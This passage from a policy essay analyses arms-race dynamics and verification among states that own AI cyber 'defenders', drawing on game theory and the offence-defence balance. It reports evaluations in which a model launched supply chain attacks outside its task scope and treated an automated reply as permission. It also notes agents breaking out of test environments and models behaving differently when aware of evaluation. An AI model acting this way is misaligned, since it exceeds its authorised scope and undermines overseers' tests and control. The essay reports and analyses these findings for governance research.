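The simple game also leaves out the protection that defenders provide against rogue systems. Let b be the protection an owner gets by arming, beyond what it gets from patches and filters at home. An owner that arms then gets 2 + b if the other does not and 1 + b if both do, and the trust threshold becomes (1 + b)/2. If b is 0.5, A has to be 75 per cent sure that B will stay unarmed. If b is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If b is above 2, both owners are better off armed than unarmed, even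 counting the danger they pose to each other.

An optimist who considers rogue systems much more dangerous than rival governments in effect believes that b is above 2. On that view, the owners would still arm, but the result would be worth having. The security dilemma objection is strongest where home defences already provide most of the protection, so that being able to act in foreign networks adds little safety and a lot of fear. B may also benefit from A's defender without owning one, if it destroys copies of a rogue system that would have spread to B. That makes it easier for B to hold back, provided that B expects A to use the defender only against such copies.

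### How rare aggressors can make a race certain

The calculation of p* takes A's opinion of B as given. In practice, A's opinion depends on what it thinks B expects of A, and vice versa. The economists Baliga and Sjöström worked out the consequences of this reasoning in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004).

Two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, the other loses d. Building has a cost c, which includes political and moral reluctance as well as money, and each government knows only its own cost. A government that builds also gains a small amount μ if its rival does not. A government whose cost is below μ is a committed armer, which will build whatever it expects its rival to do. All the others would prefer that neither side build, but would build if they were sure their rival would.

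Suppose that d is 10, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and that μ is 0.08. One government in a hundred is then a committed armer. That 1 per cent chance of facing an armed rival is enough that every government with a cost below about 0.18 would build, which is 2.2 per cent of all governments. A 2.2 per cent chance of an armed rival in turn makes building worthwhile for every government with a cost below 0.30, or 3.8 per cent of the total. After fourteen such steps, every government builds. The governments go through all of this reasoning before either has built anything, and in 98 cases out of 100 neither is a committed armer.

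Baliga and Sjöström proved that a race is the only possible outcome, however few governments are committed to arming, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c. They call this the multiplier condition. F(c) is the share of governments whose cost of building is c or less, and d is the loss to a government that doesn't build when its rival does. A government with cost c that expects every government with a lower cost to build faces an average loss of F(c) × d if it doesn't build. If that loss is at least c, it builds too, which gives the government with the next higher cost the same reason to build.

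The fear stops spreading if too few governments are in the middle. If almost every government in the example had faced a cost above 4, most would not have armed over a 1 or 2 per cent chance of meeting an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which had only greedy states and security seekers, produced no such spread when greedy states were rare. So the spread depends less on the number of aggressors than on whether there is a continuous range of governments between them and the peaceful ones.

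Great uncertainty about a rival's costs favours a race, since an even spread of costs satisfies the condition for one. If everybody knows roughly what building would cost the other side, restraint remains possible. The fear also has to be mutual. If one side's preferences are public knowledge and committed armers are rare, both sides will nearly always be able to hold back. A could therefore prevent a race by making its own motives plain, even if B's remained unclear, and inspection might help it do so.

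Jervis blamed the spiral partly on leaders who do not understand it, but the governments in this model build even though they understand it perfectly. Nobody has measured how reluctant owners of AI systems are to arm, so it is unknown whether they meet the multiplier condition. The worrying combination is that they seem to differ widely and outsiders know little about what each would give up to avoid a race. However, the model gives each government a single decision, while real owners can watch one another and adjust.

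### What talk can do

Governments may struggle to prevent an arms race by talking, because each wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful whatever it intends. Baliga and Sjöström show that if every government simply and honestly said whether it was tough or peaceful, a race would be certain.

They found a subtler pattern that works. Very tough governments, including the committed armers, speak like doves in order to keep the rival unarmed. Peaceful governments also speak like doves, sincerely. Fairly tough governments, which mostly want to do whatever their rival does, speak like hawks. The messages then lead to different outcomes:

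| Messages | What the governments do |
|---|---|
| Both speak like doves | The peaceful hold back, and any very tough government arms |
| Both speak like hawks | Neither arms |
| One speaks like a dove, the other like a hawk | Both arm |

The hawkish message in the middle row reveals that a government is fairly tough but not a committed armer, because committed armers pretend to be doves. Two hawks can therefore trust each other. A fairly tough government accepts more races in return for always knowing what its rival will do. Once the hawks have identified themselves, few nearly aggressive governments remain among the doves, so fear no longer spreads through them to the others. If committed armers are rare enough, talk cuts the probability of a race from one to almost zero.

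Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of these strategies. In 1912 Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in shipbuilding for 1913, but Germany responded hawkishly and the arms race continued. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord that limited his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, which he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded very successful arms talks with it.

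The outcome of 1935 is always a risk in the model. Whenever talk prevents an otherwise certain arms race, committed armers will sometimes arm against rivals who trusted them. Talk can also fail because governments settle into ignoring each other's words. It cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma, which Baliga and Sjöström think is likely when striking first brings a large advantage. So A and B would do best to talk before their defenders can deliver a decisive first strike.

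### The race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) models the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence as an assurance game, which it calls a "trust dilemma". It adopts two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, and argues that even these imply it should not. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would require a very rapid leap in capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

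If so, they argue, racing endangers the racing state in three ways. A rival that sees the decisive weapon coming may attack before the weapon is ready. The developer may lose control of a system strong enough to defeat armies. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only because it expected the other to.

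Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraint while the other races. That gives a p* of 1/9, so a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival is very likely to race. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because the payoff for mutual restraint is so much higher than for a mutual race.

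This is too optimistic. The gap helps, but p* also depends on what happens to a state that trusts wrongly, and under their first assumption that state ends up at its rival's mercy. If the payoff for misplaced trust is −100 instead of 0, p* rises from 11 per cent to 93 per cent. Another of their examples also requires a lot of trust. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint. If the dangers of war and a coup raised the total risk of building to 40 per cent, 60 per cent would be enough. So their case for cooperation depends heavily on leaders believing that a race would be very dangerous for themselves.

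Owners of defenders may not believe that their own systems endanger them. A defender that only hunts for malicious code is unlikely to overthrow its owner, so the owner has less reason to hold back from building it. The trust-dilemma model fits better as defenders approach superintelligence and become dangerous to the people who run them. Some analysts reject the model even for superintelligence, including Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND in their 2025 report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

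### Rivals who arm from ambition

All these models assume that most owners want safety. Some rivals want more than safety and could exploit A's restraint. In his earlier work, Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the spiral model, both sides act out of fear, and threats make the conflict worse. In the deterrence model, concessions make it worse because an aggressor is looking for weakness. The same policy can therefore prevent a war with one rival and invite one with another.

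Jervis warned that people who know about the security dilemma may see it where it does not exist. British leaders' beliefs about the causes of the First World War inclined them to think that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany content with the status quo, but it helped to destroy Europe. Baliga and Sjöström assume that mistrust causes arms races, and they acknowledge that defenders of deterrence may see an arms build-up as a way to prevent war.

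Randall Schweller argued in the 1990s that theorists had forgotten about predatory states. If every state wanted only security, he reasoned, none would have anything to fear, so serious conflicts must begin with a state that wants more. John Mearsheimer argued that fear alone is enough to make great powers seek dominance. Since a great power can never be sure of the others' intentions, he said, its surest protection is to become stronger than all of them, and it will try whenever it sees the chance. In his view, A would be foolish to hold back even if B had no ambitions today.

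In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser defended Jervis against this criticism. He argued that the dilemma provides the rational foundation for the spiral model, in which states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. Schweller's argument works only if peaceful states know that the others are peaceful, and under anarchy they usually don't. Glaser also pointed out that a greedy state may be insecure as well. If B is ambitious and also feels threatened, it has two reasons to arm, and A can at least avoid threatening it. This also limits Mearsheimer's advice, because an owner that seeks dominance frightens the others into arming or combining against it, and may end up less safe.

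Glaser's reply establishes that a race does not prove ambition, but not how likely ambition is, which A needs to know. Suppose that an ambitious B would certainly arm and that a B concerned only with safety would hold back nine times in ten. With a trust threshold of 1/2, A can hold back if it is at least 56 per cent sure that B is not ambitious. With a threshold of 5/6, it has to be at least 93 per cent sure. A more decisive first strike raises the threshold, so less suspicion of ambition is enough to start a race.

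### Telling fear from ambition

A can tell whether B is frightened or ambitious only from behaviour that would differ between the two. Peaceful speeches are weak evidence, since B would make them in either case. Timing is better evidence. If B's programme began after A's and slows when A's slows, fear is a good explanation. A programme that began before A did anything, or that speeds up when A pauses, suggests ambition. It also matters if B has held an advantage for years without using it, because a weak B has had no chance to show such restraint. Distrust caused by past aggression lasts even when a state's aims change. After 1871, other powers distrusted Bismarck because of his earlier wars, although he wanted to preserve the status quo.

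Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and conduct do not suggest that it is trying to get there first. They trace much of the talk of a race to the American technology industry, which has an interest in it. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is, which would be an example of the spiral model.

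Their evidence weighs against the claim that China's ambition has already made a race inevitable. It doesn't prove what China intends, because an ambitious government would also keep quiet about a secret programme. The evidence is also about superintelligence, and a government with no interest in superintelligence might still want a defender that can get into American networks.

Actions reveal more than words if they would set back an aggressor more than a peaceful owner. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries about how to keep AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This is sensible, but it would be a weaker signal than they imply. As they say, no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so an ambitious B would also have a reason to share such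 discoveries. A would learn more if B gave up a capability that is useful mainly for attack.

A can also test B in small steps. Jervis recommends breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side sees how the other behaves before it risks much. No single step then exposes A to a knockout blow, which can bring the threshold p* back from 5/6 towards 1/2, and A learns more about B with each completed step. Smaller stakes alone would not lower p*, since dividing every payoff by ten leaves it unchanged. An ambitious B may still cooperate until a step is large enough to be worth cheating on, as Hitler did with the naval accord.

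What B builds may be the best evidence of its intentions. If B is acting out of fear, it needs to protect its own networks and perhaps to be able to retaliate. If it builds much more offensive capability than that requires, A has grounds for suspicion, but only if A can tell which of B's capabilities serve which purpose.

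## Whether rivals can tell a defender from an attacker

A's officials can learn about B's intentions from what B builds only if protective systems look different from attacking ones. Whether they do is one of two conditions that, for Jervis, decide how severe the security dilemma is. The other is the offence-defence balance, or whether successful attack is easier and cheaper than successful defence, and the two conditions together give four possible worlds.

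### Jervis's four worlds

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still find security |
| **Rivals can tell attack from defence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous world, owners who want only safety acquire the same systems as aggressors and do best by striking first. A and B would both build defenders that can break into foreign networks, and in a crisis each would want to disable the other's defender before losing its own. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this. Governments saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, and most expected a quick victory for whoever attacked. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis says that if governments had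 known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Owners of AI systems could likewise attack first because they wrongly believe that the first strike will decide the outcome.

If defence has the advantage but nobody can tell defenders from attackers, B learns little about A's intentions from A's defender. B can still safely respond slowly and with a smaller build-up than A's. Jervis thinks most periods of history resembled this situation.

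If rivals can tell a defender from an attacker but attack has the advantage, a peaceful owner can protect itself without frightening anyone, and it gets some warning when a rival starts to build attackers. But if defence takes far more resources than attack, even a peaceful owner may give up on pure defence and build something that threatens its neighbours. In the doubly stable world, where defence has the advantage and rivals can tell the two apart, a peaceful owner has no reason to build an attacker, so an owner that builds one reveals its aggressive intent.

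A simple calculation combines the two conditions. Let d, the distinguishability of a defender, be the share of its capability that rivals can see its owner could not use against them. It runs from 0 to 1. Let m be the attacker's advantage, as in the balance condition, but now between owners, so that one unit of attack cancels m units of defence. If A adds 100 units to its defender, B sees 100 × (1 − d) units that might attack it. To feel as safe as before, B needs m times that many new units of its own. If B's units are just as ambiguous, A has to respond in turn, and each response is

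r = m × (1 − d)

times the size of the one before. The race dies out if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. When it dies out, the two sides' additions come to 100/(1 − r) units.

| World | m | d | r | Total added after A's first 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly dangerous | 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | No limit |
| Ambiguous, defence ahead | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 182 |
| Distinguishable, attack ahead | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 143 |
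| Doubly stable | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 105 |

The values are invented, and real owners do not restore their safety so mechanically. But the formula fits Jervis's view that an advantage for defence only eases the dilemma, while being able to tell a defender from an attacker nearly abolishes it. If d is 1, nobody needs to respond, whatever m is. If m is 3, the race dies out only when d is above two-thirds.

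### Where a difference could show

B could look for a difference in the model's weights, in its safeguards and permissions, in where it runs or in what it does.

A rival trying to tell whether an AI system is a defender or an attacker would probably learn least from its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it is able to do. To repair a flaw in a program, a system has to find it and understand how an intruder could exploit it, which is a large part of the work of an attack. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that advanced AI is generally neutral between attack and defence, with some exceptions, and that access, adaptability, release and safeguards strongly influence which use prevails. They point out that even a narrow model that only predicts the shapes of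 proteins can help to discover treatments and to design harmful biological agents. A small program that only labels network traffic as normal or suspicious would be more reassuring, since it cannot break into anything, but it could not stop much by itself.

AI companies' releases in 2026 illustrate the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. The public gets this model with protections against harmful use. OpenAI told reporters that it had tightened the safeguards for the later GPT-6.2 Astra and required an extra security review for broader access, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın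 yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported.

Part of the protection comes from classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, switched these filters off to measure what seven models could do in 122 simulated hacking exercises. A government with its own copy of such a model could switch them off to carry out attacks, so B learns little about A's private copy by studying the public version.

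AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed a supply chain attack on software outside the limits of its task, corrupting code that other programs depend on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

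The result's main weakness is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI still thinks it possible that the model would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. So even if A honestly promises that its defender has orders to stay out of B's networks, B has reason to worry that the defender might enter them anyway.

Filters and orders also give B very little warning. Jervis expects that a state will have time to prepare if it can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because an aggressor must first develop and deploy offensive weapons, which usually takes time. A government that already has the model can remove a filter much faster than it could build a fleet.

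Other permissions may last longer. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, so that they could defend themselves while fleeing but could not start a fight. A could similarly give its defender passwords only for A's own networks, keep no stock of unpublished software flaws, and require several officials to approve any action abroad. The model would be just as capable, but A would have to take more steps before attacking.

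Limiting where a weapon can go offers a similar reassurance. A committee of military experts between the world wars judged that weapons unable to move under their own power could only defend a state's territory. Software is much harder to confine, since a copy can cross a border in seconds. An owner can limit its movement by running the defender on machines with no outside connection. But B cannot easily see from abroad whether a connection exists, and agents repeatedly broke out of test environments in 2026. A defender confined this way also could not pursue a rogue system across the internet.

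When A's defender operates on B's machines, its actions are the easiest thing for B to observe. But a hunt for a rogue system and an attack both begin with A's system entering a network, exploring it and gaining control. The difference appears only when it disables something. Months of good behaviour would help B somewhat, but OpenAI warns in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

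Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to tell a defender from an attacker. Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. But a defender hunting a rogue system also needs surprise, because the rogue may copy itself elsewhere if it learns of the hunt. The defender therefore has a good reason to enter a rival's networks unannounced, which is also how an attacker would enter.

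### Four defensive tasks seen from outside

How threatening a defender looks depends heavily on its task.

| A's task | What A needs | What B may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Patching its own software | Skill at finding flaws and access to its own machines | A keeps some flaws secret and uses them against B |
| Making vaccines | Knowledge of dangerous germs, laboratories and factories | A protects its own people and then releases a disease |
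| Watching networks for rogue activity | Sensors wherever a rogue system might be | A reads B's secrets and maps its defences |
| Disabling a system on B's computers | A way in and control of the machine | A disables B's power stations or its defender |

A patch on A's machines cannot hurt B, but finding the flaw it fixes could help A attack B, because they run much of the same commercial software and a flaw in A's copy is usually in B's too. If A tells the supplier, B also gets the repair, but if A quietly repairs only its own copy, it has a way into B's machines. B can therefore judge A partly by how many flaws A reports, but B cannot tell how many A keeps secret.

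Even a vaccine, which only protects people, can help an aggressor. Jervis notes that criminals as well as police officers can use bulletproof vests, and that Hitler also built a line of forts. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would change their foreign policies. A large stock of vaccine could likewise free an aggressor to use a disease as a weapon. A can remove most of its rival's fear of this by sharing the vaccine or publishing how to make it. Sharing the AI system that designed the vaccine is riskier, since the system may also be able to design germs.

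A state can watch for rogue AI systems on its own networks without threatening its rivals, but monitoring a rival's networks will alarm that rival. Jervis classes systems that warn of an attack as purely defensive. A monitor on state A's own networks works much as a coastal radar station does, which can detect state B's aircraft without entering B. But a rogue system hiding on B's servers may leave no trace in A until it acts, so A will want sensors inside B. Sensors that can recognise a rogue system there can probably also record what B's ministries are doing, and the resulting map of B's networks would be valuable in an attack.

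Defense is hardest to tell from attack when A's defender disables a rogue system on B's computers. To shut down one program on a server, the defender needs enough control of the server to shut down others. The defense differs from an attack only in its target, which A can change in a moment.

France had a similar problem after the First World War. It had promised to protect its allies in Eastern Europe, and could do so only by attacking Germany if Germany moved against them. The forces it needed for this could also be used to attack Germany for other reasons, and nobody could guarantee that France would never want to do so. The same problem arises when a defender protects third countries by acting inside B.

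The security dilemma is thus hardest to resolve when defenders watch and disable systems across borders. The fears about patching and vaccines are real, but A can reduce them by sharing what it makes, which also helps B. Sharing can also reduce the need to act across borders, since A could send B a description of the rogue system and let B's defender find and delete the copies on B's soil. That would alarm B far less than if A deleted them. This fails if B lacks a good defender, distrusts the description or released the system on purpose. A rogue system would have strong reason to settle in such places, so the optimist still needs an answer for them.

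### Sorting weapons and sorting postures

Some people doubt that anyone can separate offence from defence at all. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister thought the only way to find out was to inquire into a country's intentions, but that doesn't help a government trying to learn those intentions from the weapons. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because the enemy has to come to them, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to protect its advancing troops from air attack.

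Many political scientists share these doubts. Keir Lieber questions whether the offence-defence balance explains much about war and peace. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer go further. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes their view that it is hopeless to try to read a state's intentions from its military choices, since aggressors have good reason to hide theirs.

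At the disarmament talks, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, argued that being unable to draw a precise line between offensive and defensive weapons did not mean that no weapons were clearly one or the other. Most nations there agreed that heavy tanks and large mobile guns were especially valuable to an attacker, who needs them to break through fortifications.

A better answer is to sort postures instead of hardware. A posture is the whole arrangement of forces, including where a state puts them, what it trains them to do and what it chooses not to build. For example, in the 1970s each superpower's land-based nuclear missiles were accurate enough to destroy the other's on the ground. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were of little use for finding enemy submarines. If both sides relied on submarine missiles, each could build as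 many as it liked without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. A peaceful state could also give up the weapons that hunt submarines.

A and B could try something similar by giving up tools for finding and disabling each other's defenders. Each could then strengthen its own defender without threatening the other's. Jervis saw two difficulties with the nuclear version, and both apply here. First, a state that wants to know whether its submarines are safe has to study how to hunt them, just as A has to study attacks on its own defender. Second, anti-submarine forces were also used for other purposes, such as protecting shipping. The second difficulty is worse for AI, because a rogue system may run on the same kinds of machines as B's defender, and a tool that can find and disable one can probably find and disable the other.

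So the reply to the sceptics works for home defence but only partly for hunting. An AI posture is also easier to change than a fleet of submarines, which takes a state years to replace. B would therefore want to inspect A's posture repeatedly, since last month's check may no longer hold.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The dilemma stays mild if defence is cheap enough, even when B cannot tell a defender from an attacker. Critics have said that the offence-defence balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, reply by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Sean Lynn-Jones gave a similar definition in 1995. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million,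 the balance is 3:1. Calculating this ratio does not require classifying weapons as offensive or defensive, which answers part of the critics' objection, but the ratio does not help B tell whether A intends to attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found a flaw in treating the ratio as fixed. The balance may change as both sides invest more, even if they always spend equally. In their model of hacking, a program has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to be left with

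A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose the program has 100 flaws and both sides always find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching for flaws helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different ones. It helps the defender later, when few flaws remain for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. An invader can concentrate on a gap in a small army's line, but once the defending army is large enough to fill the line, the defender's natural advantage in each local battle decides the outcome.

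Defenders win in the end only if they can cover every route. A ship defending against missiles may be unable to do so, because its interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if it fired enough of them to block every path. If so, adding missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker. Software defenders can cover every route only if they find most of the flaws and repair them faster than programmers add new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner.

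The model treats everyone who wants to fix the software as one defender, which overstates the strength of the defense if the owners are rivals. Suppose ten owners each find a random 30 of the 100 flaws. Together they will find about 97, but if each keeps its discoveries secret, 70 flaws will stay open on every owner's machines. The benefit of having many defenders therefore depends partly on owners sharing flaws they could have used to attack one another.

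Some writers on technology expect AI to change the balance between attack and defense very little. They argue that computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. Deaths in war, as a share of population, rose and fell between 1400 and 2013 without a clear long-term trend. One explanation is that every attacker also has to defend itself, so a new technology both helps and hurts it.

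The record is a good reason not to assume that each invention will overturn everything, but it is weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence. Businesses put valuable things online only if they can protect them, so a safer internet may lead to more business rather than less crime. Death rates in war depend on how much governments will sacrifice as well as how easily armies advance. The First World War was extremely bloody even though defence had the advantage. And even if the balance returned to normal after ten years, a rogue system could do irreversible harm before then.

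The newest evidence from Britain suggests that cyberattacks have become much cheaper. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models started with access to the network but no login details for its main systems. Withholding passwords from a defender may therefore protect B for less time than it once did.

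The test did not fully pit attack against defence, because no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. The models had no active safeguards, and a router error gave them an easier start than AISI intended. The network was also small and unlike those of most organisations. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

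Defenders can use the same skill. An owner could pay a few hundred dollars to have a model attack a copy of its network, then close the routes it finds. Finding flaws may become cheap for both sides, and the speed of repair would then limit how quickly defenders can close them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". This is a target, and we can't tell from it how many organisations meet it. If a defender finds two flaws a day and takes ten days to repair each, 20 known flaws are open at any time. If each repair takes twelve hours, only one is open. With a tool that finds ten times as many flaws, an organisation that still needed ten days for each repair would have 200 open, and an attacker with a similar tool could find many of them.

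Gradual improvements in defence might not make states safer at every stage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace while spending little on arms. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need many weapons to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely but shorter and less destructive. Even a short war would still be serious if it disabled a country's power grid and its protection against rogue systems. The middle of the range is also a concern because owners may have to pass through it as their defences improve.

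An owner can make that transition most safely by speeding up repairs at home. Faster repair lowers the attacker's advantage m and, unlike a larger force of hunters, gives B no new reason to respond.

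## What verification would have to show, and whether it can

If A insists on a defender that can act abroad, it can try to reassure B by letting B check A's claims about the defender. B would want to know how much computing power the defender has, which model it runs, what A uses it for, and what it would do if A ordered an attack. Each of these is harder to check than the one before, and B cares most about the last.

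*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses AI. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Baker and colleagues think the human sources could provide some assurance with little preparation. But they think states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

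### How much computing power it has

B can estimate A's computing power without A's help, because large data centres show up in satellite images and use a great deal of electricity. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states can learn in broad terms what a rival has invested in chips and power this way, but not what the chips are computing. With A's cooperation, inspectors could also count chips and attach meters, though A might still hide a data centre or spread its chips over many small sites.

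B can use the total to estimate the number of copies of the defender that A could run at once, and to judge whether A could train a stronger one. But the total is little help against a single attack. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because checking smaller ones could mean intruding on ordinary computers. The break-ins in AISI's simulated network typically cost a few hundred dollars. An attack on a well-guarded ministry would probably cost far more, but A could still run it on machines not included in the total.

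### Which model it runs

B can identify a model without seeing it by using a cryptographic commitment. A computer turns the model's weights into a short code that would change if anybody altered even one weight, and nobody can recover the weights from the code. A gives B the code when inspectors examine the defender. Later, A's chips report the code of whatever model they are running, and B compares the two codes.

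This works only if A cannot forge the reports. Some recent AI chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of what ran there, which engineers call attestation. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) notes that the underlying technology, confidential computing, is an industry standard and comes with Nvidia's newest chips. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated with AISI and Anthropic how several organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks AI companies and oversight bodies could do this at scale today.

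He would not yet trust it with state secrets. Its designers built it for commercial customers, and he warns against betting that it could withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. B would also have to trust whoever made the chips. Even a genuine report covers only the machines A has declared. The report has to cover the defender's filters, instructions and passwords as well as its weights.

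### What A uses it for

B could learn what A does with the defender from records of the defender's work, if B could trust those records. Baker and colleagues discuss a way to test them. A's data centre stores the defender's inputs and outputs. Inspectors pick some tasks at random and repeat them on a small group of computers that both sides trust. If the results match, those records are probably genuine. Power meters then show whether the recorded work accounts for all the computing the chips did. If it accounts for only 80 per cent, A has to explain the rest.

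The method catches large violations better than small ones. Suppose the defender carries out 10,000 tasks in a month, ten of which are attacks, and inspectors repeat 500. They have about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one attack. The defender would probably leave the attacks out of its records anyway, and the meters would not reveal the omission, because ten tasks in 10,000 are within their margin of error. Inspectors might also fail to recognise an attack, because a hunt for a rogue system begins with the same steps as an attack.

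Somebody inside A's programme might report what the records leave out. Whistleblower schemes need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A small operation needs few people, so few could report it.

Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For weapons that contain AI, they expect verification to be very limited now and still limited in five years. A defender that runs in a data centre looks like one of the easier cases to verify. But if A's armed forces run it, they may be as secretive about it as about any other weapon.

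### What it would do if ordered to attack

Inspectors can order the defender to attack a simulated network and see whether it refuses. If it obeys even once, they know it is willing to attack, but they learn much less if it always refuses, because a defender that would obey one such order in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of refusing 300 in a row. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which Apollo found that models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behaviour.

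A real order to attack might be disguised as a defensive one. A's officials could tell the defender that a rogue system was running on the computers that control B's power grid. A defender that couldn't check this independently might shut down the grid, even if it sincerely refused to attack anyone.

B can at most hope to confirm that A could not turn the defender against B quickly or secretly. For instance, if the model refuses aggressive orders and A would need two weeks and the help of many people to replace it, B would have some warning. Inspectors could collect evidence of these obstacles, but no inspection of the defender can establish what A's next government will want, so B would still have no guarantee that A will never attack.

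### How good an inspection has to be

An inspection can be useful even if it often misses things. Suppose B thinks it 70 per cent likely that A is purely defensive and 30 per cent likely that A has a hidden attack capability. An inspection would expose a hidden capability with probability v and would never find one if there were none. The chance that A is innocent and passes is 0.7, and the chance that A is guilty and passes is 0.3 × (1 − v). After a clean result, B's trust in A is therefore

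0.7/(0.7 + 0.3(1 − v)).

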